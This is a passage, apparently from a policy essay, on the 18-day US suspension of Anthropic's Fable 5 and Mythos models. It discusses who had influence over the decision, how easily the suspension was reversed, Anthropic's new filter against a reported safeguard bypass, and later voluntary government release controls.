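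The customers had much less influence. Spencer Fane points out that the government neither notified nor consulted the businesses whose work it had interrupted. Foreign governments had even less influence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it days later. French politicians concluded that countries should control their own AI, since a foreign government could cut off any AI it supplied. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would also prevent countries from building their own.

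The third advantage was that the models still existed and their engineers still worked at Anthropic, so the company could switch Fable 5 back on the day after Lutnick withdrew the order. Before then, government researchers could test the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic could compare it with rival models still in use. The original order made some of this harder by shutting out Anthropic's foreign staff, who, Rozenshtein warned, might include the people needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

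The government also accepted a condition that Anthropic could meet. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build safeguards that are impossible to bypass, so if officials had demanded them, Fable 5 might still be offline. Iraq faced a similar problem when it had to account for weapons it had already destroyed. The new filter more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a small scope error, but Anthropic can keep adjusting it.

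### One company and eighteen days

Lutnick's order covered two Anthropic models. The company could keep training new systems, and its older models and its competitors' models stayed available. Chatham House makes the related criticism that restricting models just before release doesn't slow the development of more advanced ones. A ban on development would be much harder to reverse after 30 years than this suspension was after 18 days. Many of the engineers would have retired, and any system the ban had prevented would still have to be built.

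The government also kept its power to suspend models after the suspension ended. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners. An executive order of June 2 had promised that cooperation would be voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary procedure.
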